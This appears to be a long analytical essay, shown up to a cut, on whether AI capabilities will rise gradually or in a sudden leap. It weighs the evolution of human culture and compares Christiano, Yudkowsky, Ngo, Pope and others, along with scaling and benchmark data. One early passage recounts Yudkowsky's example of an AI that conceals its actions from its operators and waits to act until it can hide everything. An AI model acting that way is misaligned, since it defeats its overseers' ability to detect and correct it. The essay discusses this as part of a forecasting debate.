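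In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) compares the chimpanzee's situation to that of a company that keeps improving its products but has no sales department. When the chief executive finally creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company could make that mistake for long only if it cared oddly little about profit, and AI companies do care about profit.

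Christiano gives two reasons why selection might not favor something that later brings enormous success. Selection isn't affected by how useful a skill will be to an animal's distant descendants, and it acts on individuals, whereas much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. He adds that individuals barely benefit from passing knowledge to the next generation. This is too strong, because parents who teach their children may have more grandchildren. In Birch and Heyes's account, cumulative culture began with skills that spread in this way.

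Christiano's rule also implies that an AI system's ability to seize power could jump while its usefulness rises smoothly, because developers don't try to give systems that ability. His argument therefore requires usefulness and power to rise together. In 2021 he argued that they would, because earlier systems could have done practically the same things as a world-ending system. That is plausible for skills that customers pay for, such as programming, but less plausible for Yudkowsky's example of an AI that hides its actions from its operators. Yudkowsky argued that a system that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait, and that one that could hide everything would act.

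### What selection was favouring

In reply to the argument from human evolution, AI Impacts says that selection favoured the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and that it is unclear whether humans are disproportionately better at this than earlier hominins were. Christiano likewise thinks that humans' advantage over chimpanzees is much smaller at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for than at technology.

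Population figures give this some support. There were roughly 5 million people when farming began, and they had already spread to every continent except Antarctica. A common estimate puts the number of chimpanzees at about a million as recently as 1900. Humans were clearly more successful, but what selection favours is closer to number of living descendants than to spaceflight, and by that measure the gap was modest until people had farms.

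If AI Impacts is right, selection for human-like success could have produced a human-like but somewhat less capable animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain. The nearest known case is *Homo floresiensis*, which had an ape-sized brain and apparently made stone tools. Its ancestors had probably depended on tools for a long time, so it is the sort of animal one would expect on this view. But making stone flakes is a small part of what humans can do.

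AI Impacts calls the argument weak but says that further research could make it compelling. It asks how plausible it is that selection favoured, even indirectly, any abilities in which humans are radically superior to apes. A huge human advantage in something that selection had favoured all along, such as outwitting rivals, would be a problem for Christiano. In the tests by Herrmann and colleagues, young children's clearest advantage over apes was in social learning. But nobody knows how strongly selection favoured social learning in the ancestors that humans share with other apes.

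AI Impacts would also like to quantify the relationship between brain size and intelligence. The two seem to be correlated among living people, and small differences in intelligence appear to go with large differences in some abilities, such as devising new theories in physics. If differences in brain size caused the differences in intelligence, a much larger artificial brain might be enormously better at such work. But the correlation is weak and doesn't establish that size is the cause.

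### A limit on what the leap can prove

Christiano also made a point about probability: the prior probability of his story puts an upper limit on how much the human leap can tell us about intelligence. The limit follows from Bayes' rule. Let the two hypotheses be that minds in general have a threshold and that they don't. Observing the leap changes the odds between them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(leap, if there is a threshold) / P(leap, if there is none)

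The top of the fraction is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. For the bottom, let *q* be the probability of Christiano's story in a world with no general threshold, and suppose the story would produce the leap if true. Then the leap has a probability of at least *q* without a threshold, so the fraction is at most 1/*q*. With *q* = 0.3, the leap favours a general threshold by at most about 3.3 to 1. The last column below is for someone who initially gave a threshold a 10% chance.

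| Probability of the story (*q*) | Largest factor in favour of a threshold | Highest new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 12% |

The limit holds even if the story is false, as long as the story was reasonably likely. But it limits only the change in the odds, so someone who started at 50% could reach 77% with *q* at 0.3. According to Alexander, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

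The limit is higher if the story would not reliably produce so large a leap. If it would do so only half the time, the factor for *q* = 0.3 could be as high as 6.7. We may also set *q* too high, because it should be the probability one would have given the story before knowing what happened to humans, and Christiano devised the story with that knowledge. Yudkowsky raised this objection, arguing that theories that explain away a few awkward facts often have rather low prior probabilities.

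The human leap is weaker evidence for a general threshold because other explanations could account for it without one. One is Ngo's suggestion that humans leapt ahead because they had no other intelligent species to learn from. Observer selection may weaken the evidence further.

A value of *q* far below 0.1 would be hard to defend. Everyone in this debate accepts that selection lacks foresight and that the traits it favours change, but it is doubtful whether an ape could easily have become much better at culture if selection had favoured that.

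### Why other animals lack culture

Ngo focuses on culture rather than technology or science because a primitive form of culture is easier to describe. He divides human intelligence into general skills such as memory and abstraction, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at general and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones. Even parrots, which can form words, have nothing like a primitive language.

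He considers three explanations and gives each a rough probability of being the most important one:

| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability | Which view of AI it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without more general and social ability | 40% | Sudden progress |
| Selection did not favour the skills directly | 45% | Smooth progress |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without more general and social ability | 15% | Sudden progress |

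Ngo cites Lewis and Laland's fidelity model to support the idea that culture is of little use to most animals. In the model, slightly more accurate copying preserves skills for much longer. He adds Robin Dunbar's theory that human brains grew to cope with larger groups, where culture might also be more useful. In either case, the value of culture could rise steeply as other abilities improved. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to teach than others, so each might have its own abrupt jump while the number of skills an animal could pass on rose steadily. Ngo conceded the point but thought fidelity would matter more where some skills are prerequisites for others.

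Christiano's explanation depends on selection not having favoured culture directly. One good reason it might not have is that language is useless to a lone speaker. Listeners also need some protection against lies, and speakers need something in return for honest information. But many kinds of altruism face the same problems and may have evolved first among relatives. Kevin Laland suggests in *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony* that language began that way too. Ngo finds it hard to see why chimpanzees would have evolved altruism but not simple culture if culture would have helped them even more. He still considers Christiano's explanation the most likely, because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

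The models of culture and language support Christiano's view more than Ngo allows. In these models, the first individuals with a talent for copying or communicating can gain little from it, which could hold the trait back even if it would benefit a whole group once it was common. Altruism towards relatives can overcome this obstacle only if several relatives already share the trait.

Ngo finds the complexity of cultural skills the hardest to judge. Human infants learn language very easily, and this ability may have depended on earlier selection for general thinking. If so, AI developers might add an important skill very quickly once their systems had the abilities it depends on, even if they had wanted it from the start.

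### What developers might overlook

Ngo questions Christiano's argument on two points. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He doubts that AI developers will do this partly because the field dismissed neural networks, which it now relies on, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple versions of them. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help a chimpanzee.

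Christiano could reply that researchers in other fields also overlook good ideas, but AI Impacts still found few discontinuities in technology. Ngo answers that modern AI differs from most technologies because an automatic training process does most of the detailed design. People therefore understand less about how a system works and are more likely to miss something important. They may also fail to specify what they want and train on whatever is easy to measure, hoping the skills carry over to other tasks. Ngo gives GPT-3 as an example of this. Training could then miss the same kinds of things that natural selection missed.

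A discovery might also have a larger effect if it comes late, when developers have more computing power. Suppose an insight doubles what a system can do with its hardware. If developers find it when they have one unit of computing power, they gain one unit of performance, but if they find it when they have 100, they gain 100. An insight that merely replaces a unit of computing power matters less as hardware grows. Ngo was very uncertain which kind predominated but thought AI research was moving towards insights that multiply the value of hardware.

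He also argues that progress in AI could be smoother because people can fill the gaps in what a system can do, whereas a wild animal has to do everything it needs to survive. An AI system that lacks some important ability can therefore still be useful, and become more useful as the gaps close.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Ngo's question about oversights misses the point. He thinks the target of the optimisation matters, not the skill of the optimiser. He would still expect smooth progress from developers as clumsy as natural selection, provided they kept judging their systems by usefulness. He gives the example of a physicist who learns some abstract algebra for a research project. Years of physics make the algebra easy, so the physicist's skill at algebra would jump without a similar jump in physics. Calling the late start on algebra an oversight would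 be misleading, because the physicist was never trying to learn it.

Ngo replied that culture eventually helped humans to have vastly more descendants, so one could equally say that selection was optimizing for fitness, but badly. Shah accepted that this was not wrong but did not find it useful. He asked Ngo whether a particular monkey with a mutation for simple culture would have more children. If it wouldn't, evolution was never selecting for culture, however much culture helped later generations. By contrast, a developer who finds that a modification makes a system more useful has every reason to keep it.

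Shah is right that poor optimisation alone doesn't produce jumps, and he pointed out that better understanding can, as it did with nuclear weapons. But his reply assumes that developers can measure usefulness well enough to notice small steps towards an important ability. If they judge systems on tasks for which that ability makes no difference, they aren't selecting for it, just as natural selection wasn't selecting for science. Yudkowsky made a related complaint in 2021, that Christiano's forecast requires an industry in which everyone already knows which research paths are profitable and is funding them. He noted that the Wright brothers and the builders of the first nuclear reactor worked far from where most people were investing.

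Christiano agreed that jumps are easier where few people have invested. He attributed the sudden progress of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, to Go programming moving from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and expected such gains to become rarer as spending on AI rose. This expectation is reasonable for established methods but weaker for an approach that everyone has dismissed.

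Another commenter multiplied Ngo's two percentages to estimate that Christiano had a 15% chance of being right, assuming he needs a yes to both questions and the answers are independent. The commenter asked why Ngo had nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden takeoff. Ngo answered that he was criticising a rebuttal to one piece of support for a larger argument, and that with each step away from that argument he was less confident that the debate was still about the right thing. He also admitted that the two questions are hard to separate, which makes the multiplication doubtful.

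### A small change with wide effects

In his 2021 reply, Yudkowsky conceded that evolution had not been selecting for generality in either humans or chimpanzees, and that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers do aim for it. But he thought his argument from the small number of added genes still held, because if a small change in design can have such wide effects, that is a fact about the space of possible minds, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

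He also used business examples to support his claim that 95% of the technology may not produce even 10% of the effect. He argued that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions a year earlier, and that no company with most of Amazon's ideas is worth a tenth as much. But he chose famous successes in markets where the winner takes most of the business. These examples show that a near-complete precursor can have little effect, but they don't show how often this happens.

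A simple calculation shows where the two men agree and where they differ. Suppose power equals brainpower multiplied by skill at sharing knowledge. Selection raises an ape's brainpower to 100 while its skill at sharing stays at 0.01, so its power is 1. A simple change then raises that skill to 1, and power jumps to 100. Developers who value sharing from the start might make the same change when their system's brainpower is only 1. Its power would rise from 0.01 to 1, and would then reach 100 only as brainpower grew. Power jumps a hundredfold in both cases, as Yudkowsky says, but the developers' jump comes while the system is still weak.

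Christiano expects AI to follow the developers' path, with general ability appearing early, while systems are still weak. Yudkowsky called this very plausible but not reassuring, because someone could soon give such a system a hundred times more computing power, and it might start with skills that early hominins lacked, such as writing computer code. The dispute is then about how fast brainpower grows after general ability appears, and the comparison with chimpanzees provides little evidence about that.

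They also disagreed about whether one process of improvement can overtake another without warning. Christiano argued that a new process takes over when it is about as fast as the old one, as cultural evolution must have done with genetic evolution. Yudkowsky asked when in hominin history intelligence had been as fast as natural selection. The archaeological record suggests a rough answer. Brains grew while handaxes stayed much the same, but by the later Middle Stone Age local traditions came and went far faster than ordinary selection could enlarge a brain. Culture became the faster process somewhere in between, probably over hundreds of thousands of years, which is the kind of gradual crossover that Christiano's view predicts.

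Christiano persuaded Alexander not to give the chimpanzee comparison much weight. Alexander noted that Yudkowsky kept returning to this analogy even though he wanted to reason about how AI would work instead of trading analogies.

### Breeding monkeys for civilisation

Ngo proposed a thought experiment that isolates the disagreement. Breeders take monkeys and, in each generation, select the ones that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until the monkeys build one. Ngo asks whether the monkeys would progress much more smoothly than human ancestors did, or in much the same way. He thinks Christiano would expect smoother progress, but he himself leans slightly towards progress similar to that of human ancestors. Shah expects smoother progress, provided that the breeders can reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo chose monkeys rather than chimpanzees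 because chimpanzees may already have had so much general ability that a jump was unavoidable.

Selective breeding is closer to what AI developers do than natural selection is. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that a breeder shapes the environment animals develop in, much as AI developers choose a model's training text. The post is about whether AI systems will acquire the goals their developers intend, but the same reasoning applies to abilities.

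If the only obstacle to culture was that selection did not favour it, the breeders should soon see results. Ngo suggests that a change is simple if moderately strong selection could produce it in about 100,000 years. At the ordinary rate that Du and colleagues used, brains would grow by only about 6% in that time, and tripling them in the same period would take selection about nineteen times as strong. So unless the breeders selected very strictly, a simple change would have to come mostly from how monkeys learn rather than from larger brains.

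The breeders would probably have some copying ability to select for, since even chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn from companions skills that they failed to invent alone. They could also choose the first good copiers as parents, even though copying did not yet give those animals an advantage. Both points support Christiano and Shah's view.

The fidelity model supports the opposite conclusion. Below the critical value, monkeys that copied slightly better than others would still lose skills faster than they improved them. Breeders who judged only by accumulated culture would see almost nothing for many generations, then a rapid change. If they measured copying itself, they would see steady progress throughout. So whether the path looks smooth depends partly on whether the breeders know what to measure, and Ngo doubts that AI developers do.

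The experiment also depends on human development having been abrupt, but it was abrupt only after farming began. Brains hardly changed in that period, so no stage of breeding corresponds to it. Breeders who produced monkeys as capable as the people of 100,000 years ago would still have to wait for the monkeys to multiply and accumulate skills, unless the breeders taught them what humans already know.

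## What changes when a learner starts with human culture

AI developers train language models on an enormous collection of human writing, so the models start with the results of a process that took hominins hundreds of thousands of years. Premise 5 requires either that AI systems have not yet passed the human threshold or that they face another one like it. If the human leap came from culture starting to accumulate, a system that starts with that culture seems to have no such leap left to make.

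### A fast learner built by a slow one

The best-known prediction of a human-like leap in AI is the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) expects that some team's AI will begin to work well far outside its training conditions and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. (He also predicts that the developers' methods of directing the system will fail at that point, which is a separate question.) He thinks the system probably would not need training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without being selected over generations for rocket engineering. As evidence, he points out that progress in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity accelerated sharply once humans used machines. His prediction does not require the AI to rewrite itself, because humans far outstrip other animals without being able to redesign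 their own brains.

The prediction involves two learning processes, one of which builds the other. Natural selection slowly built brains, and brains learn quickly within a lifetime. In a follow-up post, Soares notes that when technological knowledge later grew rapidly, it accumulated in culture and textbooks, not in genes. The slow process in AI is training, usually by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. Soares thinks a trained system could likewise start making gains that don't come from gradient descent. Forecasts extrapolated from the pace of training would then be badly wrong.

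One reply Soares usually hears is that humans owed their advantage to the invention of culture, and that nothing inside an existing culture could repeat it. He lists this reply but chooses not to argue the point there.

### What each generation lost

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, developed a detailed version of that reply, which won first prize in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. His argument starts from the genetic bottleneck, the limit on how much information genes can pass to the next generation. Animals learn throughout their lives, but when they die their learning disappears, and only a slight change in the species' genes carries over. Human culture preserved some of the learning. Pope estimates how much difference this made:

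1. If a brain makes two learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation.
2. Natural selection makes one update per generation.
3. If culture keeps one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, it keeps about 120,000 updates.
4. Culture therefore advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

On this account, brains had been improving smoothly, with no sudden jump in generality. The improvement mattered little while each brain had to start learning from nothing. Culture then allowed people to use an enormous amount of learning that had previously been wasted.

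Pope thinks AI training has no comparable waste. To imitate evolution, a developer would have to train a model for a billion steps, slightly adjust the training set-up, delete the model and start again. Real developers put most of their computing power into a single large model, which keeps what it learns in training. Pope doubts that preparing for GPT-4's final training run took OpenAI as much computing power as the run itself. Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another, but with a far smaller ratio of inner to outer computing power. One such method used 10 to 40 times more computing power in the inner process than in the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

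Developers do lose something by training each new model from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest, so reusing all of that training perfectly would add about 11%. If each uses three times as much, perfect reuse would add 50%, which is still far less than a factor of 100,000.

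Pope's estimate for culture is much shakier. It treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, although selection acts on thousands of individuals and much of what a brain learns is of no use to anyone else. Taken literally, it also contradicts the archaeological record. One 20-year generation of culture would achieve as much as two million years of selection, yet hominins may have had cumulative culture for 590,000 years before anyone farmed. Either they kept far less than one part in 10,000 of what they learned for most of that time, or what they kept was worth far less than he assumes.

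By the same arithmetic, culture would match the speed of genes if it kept only one part in 1.2 billion of what people learned. That share could have risen slowly, so Pope's mechanism is compatible with either a gradual or a sudden change. His argument about AI still holds, because it depends only on there being a large loss in evolution and no similar loss in training.

### Other ways to pass on learning

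Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2023 that Pope's version of evolutionary history was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many species pass on information outside their genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers influence their offspring through hormones, and beavers inherit dams. Since so many ways around the genetic bottleneck had already evolved, Kulveit finds it suspicious that getting around it should still have offered a huge gain.

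Kulveit points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex. He thinks they could carry a great deal of information from parent to offspring, so limited capacity can't be why monkeys have no technology. His example is weakened by the fact that monkeys imitate rather little, and the neurons may have some other main use.

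Kulveit also imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string gives a human ancestor 50% more offspring. The ancestors had long been able to pass on much longer messages, but progress would jump only when someone found the string. Symbolic language might have been a discovery of this kind. He compares it to connecting modems to an old telephone line, which lets the same wires carry much more data.

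Pope answered that the other channels are saturated, meaning that they already carry about as much as they ever will. They give each generation a fixed advantage, whereas human culture gives each generation a larger advantage than the last. Suppose that genes add one unit of useful information per generation, that a saturated channel always supplies 50 units, and that human culture adds ten units per generation:

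| Generations | Genes alone | With a saturated channel | With accumulating culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 110,000 |

A young chimpanzee benefits from learning to crack nuts from its mother, but its distant descendants will probably learn much the same technique. This lack of accumulation answers the objection that other animals have culture too. It also fits the animal experiments, in which companions passed on a skill but researchers did not see them improve it.

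Pope's revised account doesn't explain why human culture stopped being saturated. One possible answer is that copying fidelity rose past its critical value. Kulveit concluded that the account still contained a threshold that only humans had crossed, and that the threshold's cause and size remained unexplained. Pope said he had not set out to explain why humans were the exception. He argued that the wasted learning was necessary for the leap, even if other conditions also had to be met.

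So Pope may be right that the leap drew on learning that had previously been wasted, and still not have identified what triggered it. This matters for AI if the trigger was a discovery, because a discovery like Kulveit's string could produce a jump without a large stock of wasted learning, and AI developers might come across one too.

### Other gains of similar size

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, argues that an AI leap need not have the same cause as the human one. Pope himself allows for two routes to a fast takeoff. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating once they contribute more than people do. They could also gather new training data, perhaps by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. Pope expects either route to produce a smaller relative jump than culture gave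 humans. He also thinks developers could study both processes in existing systems.

Mowshowitz sees no reason to expect a smaller jump. He thinks AI development would go orders of magnitude faster if an AI could do a human researcher's job at machine speed and in many copies. He considers both routes very similar to what people did when they taught each other and their children. He accepts that AIs would automate some research roles before others, but doubts this would make the change gradual in any useful sense. Farming societies lasted millennia, industrial ones centuries and the information age decades, so a takeoff lasting a few years would continue the pattern.

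The order of automation matters more than he allows. Suppose AIs do 90% of research work a thousand times faster, while the other 10%, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. Research then goes only about ten times faster. With 99% automated, it goes about 90 times faster. Research would therefore speed up by several orders of magnitude only when very little slow work remained. People would see a long period of moderate acceleration first, although the last stage could still be abrupt.

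Another possible gain is in learning efficiency. People learn from far less text than GPT-4 needed, and Pope, in a reply to Mowshowitz, infers from this that far more efficient designs exist. A person may hear and read a few hundred million words by age 20, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion word fragments, roughly a thousand times as many. That factor is much smaller than the one in Pope's account of culture, but AI would improve very suddenly if a developer closed the gap in a single step. Closing it could equally take dozens of separate discoveries.

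Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether the human leap is evidence about AI. Pope says that the genetic bottleneck made a leap nearly certain whether or not minds in general are prone to leaps, so observing one should not change anyone's forecast for AI. This is Christiano's limit when *q*, the probability of a leap without a general threshold, is close to 1. Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had instead developed steadily over millions of years, we would surely expect smoother progress in AI, so the actual history must be at least slight evidence against smooth progress.

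Mowshowitz's logic is sound, but Pope considers the alternative history almost impossible, and if he is right, the real one provides very little evidence. A *q* of nearly 1 seems too high. Hominins who probably had some cumulative culture went hundreds of thousands of years with little visible progress, so a much slower history isn't hard to imagine. Pope's mechanism is still a good reason to avoid a low *q*, and so to treat the human leap as weak evidence.

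### Steps that happen only once

Vinding goes further than Pope, arguing that if symbolic language and cumulative technology are zero-to-one steps, an AI that starts with both can never repeat them. He gives the example of astronomy, where physicists already predict the planets' motion so accurately that a better theory could add little. He also thinks no refinement in biology can match the change from knowing nothing about evolution to understanding it.

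Hanson says that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly, whereas people can understand a lot about minds more capable than their own. The writer Ramez Naam similarly points out that physicists can already calculate limits on what a civilisation could do if it had turned its whole solar system into a computer.

This is a fair objection to the idea that advanced AI would be as mysterious to people as people are to chimpanzees. But understanding a stronger opponent in general terms gives little protection against it, as Vinding's own chess example shows. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating, a beginner has about 300 points and Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882, the highest human rating. Vinding cites estimates of about 3,600 for the best possible play, so most of the scale lies within the human range. Computers took more than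 four decades and a millionfold increase in computing power to get from beating a novice to beating Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The slow climb supports the view that progress is gradual, at least in chess. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent wins less than 2% of the available points, so the short distance left above Carlsen is enough to decide nearly every game. A different method can also move through the human range quickly. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and overtook a leading chess program after about four hours of training, although its method drew on decades of research.

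The claim about technology is harder to defend, because the first step need not be the largest. The first farmers had inherited cumulative technology, yet total energy use has grown roughly 20,000-fold since their time. Vinding could count all this growth as part of the same step, since he says both leaps happened gradually through culture, mostly between early humans and people today. But if the step has lasted this long and has sped up in recent centuries, there is no reason to think it has just finished.

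In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) imagines a designer who created humans 100,000 years ago and comes back today, astonished by what they have done. He is confident that another visit in 100,000 years would astonish her even more, so he denies that the change was a single step from no science to some science. His forecast is a guess, but the past two centuries already fit continuing change better than a one-time step.

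The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also attribute human power to accumulated knowledge and tools. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, which makes them "superintelligent" compared with people before technology. Similarly, E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, if we think of it as a property of collective systems.

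This view fits the period since farming began, when human power grew enormously and human brains hardly changed. It explains less about chimpanzees, which don't become as powerful as humans when people surround them with tools and books. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will not be more intelligent in any useful sense than people working with AI, because people can incorporate other intelligences into their own. They accept that chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess program can do little better than defer to it.

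Their conclusion doesn't follow from the history they describe. If power comes from knowledge and tools, a machine that can use them may also become powerful without a human partner. The history weakens the case for a leap caused by a better brain, but it gives no reason to expect that people will remain the ones who use the tools.

### Knowledge without the process behind it

AI systems may have inherited the products of culture without the ability to continue it. Byrnes argues that cultural progress requires people to do three things: produce and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. He thinks Pope's argument covers only the first. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without receiving any new information, because they can tell which ideas make sense and build on them.

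Early in 2025, Byrnes judged that released AI models did not have this combination to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake during a conversation but couldn't then correct its permanent knowledge, as a person can. He warned that unreleased models might already be changing this.

In his exchange with Mowshowitz, Pope described one way for a model to learn from its own work. The model makes many attempts at a task, a judge picks out the better ones, and developers train the next model on those. The judge can be a person, another model or an automatic test. Suppose that 10% of the first model's answers are good and that the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Half of the accepted answers are then good. If each new model reproduces the mix it learned from, the share of good answers rises from 10% to 50%, then 90%, then 99%.

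If the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, nothing improves. If it accepts bad answers even slightly more often, each round makes the model worse. There is therefore a critical value, much like the one for copying fidelity, and a slightly better judge could turn decline into improvement. Improvement stops once nearly all the answers are good, so further progress needs harder problems and a judge that still works on them.

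The rules of chess determine who won, and programs such as Lean can check a formal mathematical proof. But Pope notes that nobody has a reliable and easy test for which of two scientific theories or engineering designs is better, so in most fields the judge's scores eventually stop reflecting real quality. Byrnes replies that people built modern mathematics without proof checkers, using judgement that improved with practice. He expects future AI systems to acquire this kind of judgement in every field.

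That would be a serious candidate for the second half of premise 5. Starting with human knowledge would not rule out a threshold, because the threshold is in how knowledge is improved. But judgement could become good enough in one field at a time, just as different skills have different critical population sizes in Henrich's model. Progress across all fields would then look smoother than progress in any one of them. Byrnes himself would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps one lasting a couple of years.

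### How AI systems differ from early humans

Most of the differences between AI systems and early humans could make progress either smoother or more sudden.

| Difference | Why progress could be gradual | Why it could be sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited text | Systems get the first benefits of culture while they are still weak | A system that learns to build on knowledge has a vast stock to start from |
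| Exact copying | Systems have no fidelity threshold left to cross | One capable system can quickly become thousands |
| Shared weights | Copies have the same blind spots | A lesson from one copy can reach all of them |
| Speed | Experiments, construction and adoption still take time | Each round of improvement can be much shorter |
| Weak learning after deployment | Systems lose much of what they could learn in use | A solution would let them keep it |

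Human progress was probably delayed in part because people at first had nothing worth copying. An AI system that crossed a similar threshold today would not have this problem, because it could learn from what people have already written. But text mainly teaches a system what people already know. Pope expects that a system entering a new field will have to gather new data there, as scientists do.

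Exact copying weakens the first half of premise 5. When nothing is lost in transmission, copying fidelity is 1 and a skill can last indefinitely. In Henrich's formula, *α* falls to zero, which removes the need for a minimum population. AI systems therefore don't face the threshold that hominins may have crossed. But exact copying also makes any later advance spread much faster. Another AI engineer requires only a file transfer and enough hardware to run the copy, rather than the two decades of upbringing and education a human engineer needs.

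Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, the parameters that store what it has learned. If developers train the model on what one copy experienced, they can update all the others too. The disadvantage is that the copies lack variety, and in Henrich's model a large population helps only if its members vary. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them may find few ideas that a thousand would have missed. Giving the copies different tasks and instructions would restore some of the variety.

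The process that slowly built up human skills could run much faster in AI systems without working any differently. If each transmission took a week instead of a generation, the stock of skills that doubled every 1,900 years in the earlier example would double every 16 months, and a thousandfold increase would take 13 years instead of 19,000. Crossing the threshold could therefore have large effects within a decade for AI systems, though it had no quick effect for hominins.

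Narayanan and Kapoor expect speed to matter less than this. They say that few real tasks require superhuman speed, and that people can build narrow automatic tools for those that do, as they have for controlling nuclear reactors. They also note that electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change the economy, because people had to develop applications and adopt them. Such delays would slow the conversion of ability into power, but would slow the growth of ability itself much less, especially in fields like mathematics that need no physical experiments.

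Copying, shared weights and speed mostly make sudden change more likely. They affect how quickly change would happen after AI systems crossed a threshold, but they are not evidence that a threshold exists.

Weak learning after deployment is the only way AI systems resemble the animals in Pope's account. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4 and then opening a new conversation to test whether it had retained the explanation. Whatever a model works out in a conversation is lost at the end unless someone saves it. Pope's argument that training wastes little doesn't cover this loss.

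The loss is probably much smaller than the one in evolution. Suppose a company uses ten times as much computing power to run a model as it used to train it. If all that use produced lasting learning at the same rate as training, the model's total learning would rise elevenfold. Pope's estimate for culture is a factor of 100,000. The real gain could be larger if practical work teaches things that text cannot. Customers would also pay for a system that remembered even part of what it learned on the job, so on Christiano's view companies should work on this weakness early and release each partial solution as they find it.

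## What AI systems built so far show

AI systems themselves provide the most direct evidence on premise 5, the claim that they still have a threshold ahead of them. The size version of the argument has been tested the longest.

### A thousandfold increase in size

OpenAI's models improved greatly as they grew about a thousandfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but language models' average skill at predicting text seems to improve smoothly with size.

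In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. They fitted a formula to the models' prediction error, which measures how badly a model guesses the next piece of text. The part of the error that depends on the number of parameters, *N*, is:

406.4 / *N*^0.34

Tripling a model's size, *N*, multiplies the error that greater size could still remove by 3^(−0.34), or 0.69. Each tripling therefore removes the same share of that error, 31%, whatever the starting size, and a thousandfold increase removes 90% of it. However, all of these models were much smaller than GPT-3, and an average over all kinds of text can hide abrupt changes in particular skills.

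When OpenAI tested GPT-3 on arithmetic in 2020, a version with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit sums right and less than 10% of three-digit sums. The full version, with 175 billion parameters, got about 80% of three-digit sums right. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued that many such jumps result from how the tests are scored. If one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, a model can get steadily better at predicting individual digits for a long time before its score rises. They examined sudden gains that researchers had reported on a large collection of tests and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules that gave little or no partial credit.

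This is a good reason to doubt that anything changed suddenly inside the models, but a weaker reason to dismiss the jumps. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right measure of usefulness. In such cases the threshold comes from the task, and smooth progress in ability can still produce a jump in what a system can accomplish.

### The general trend

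The research institute Epoch AI combines more than fifty tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks overall progress. It estimates both the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model, so it can still rank models once the older tests have become too easy. The units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

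Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with growth speeding up around April 2024. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, also began growing 40% faster in October 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced that month.

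AI development sped up, but the new trend was about as regular as the old one. In November 2026 Globaia put the best score at 174 and asked whether the latest jump was a one-off. Epoch AI had switched the index to a new statistical model on 4 November (*Our latest work*), so some of the apparent jump may come from the new method.

### A jump on one test

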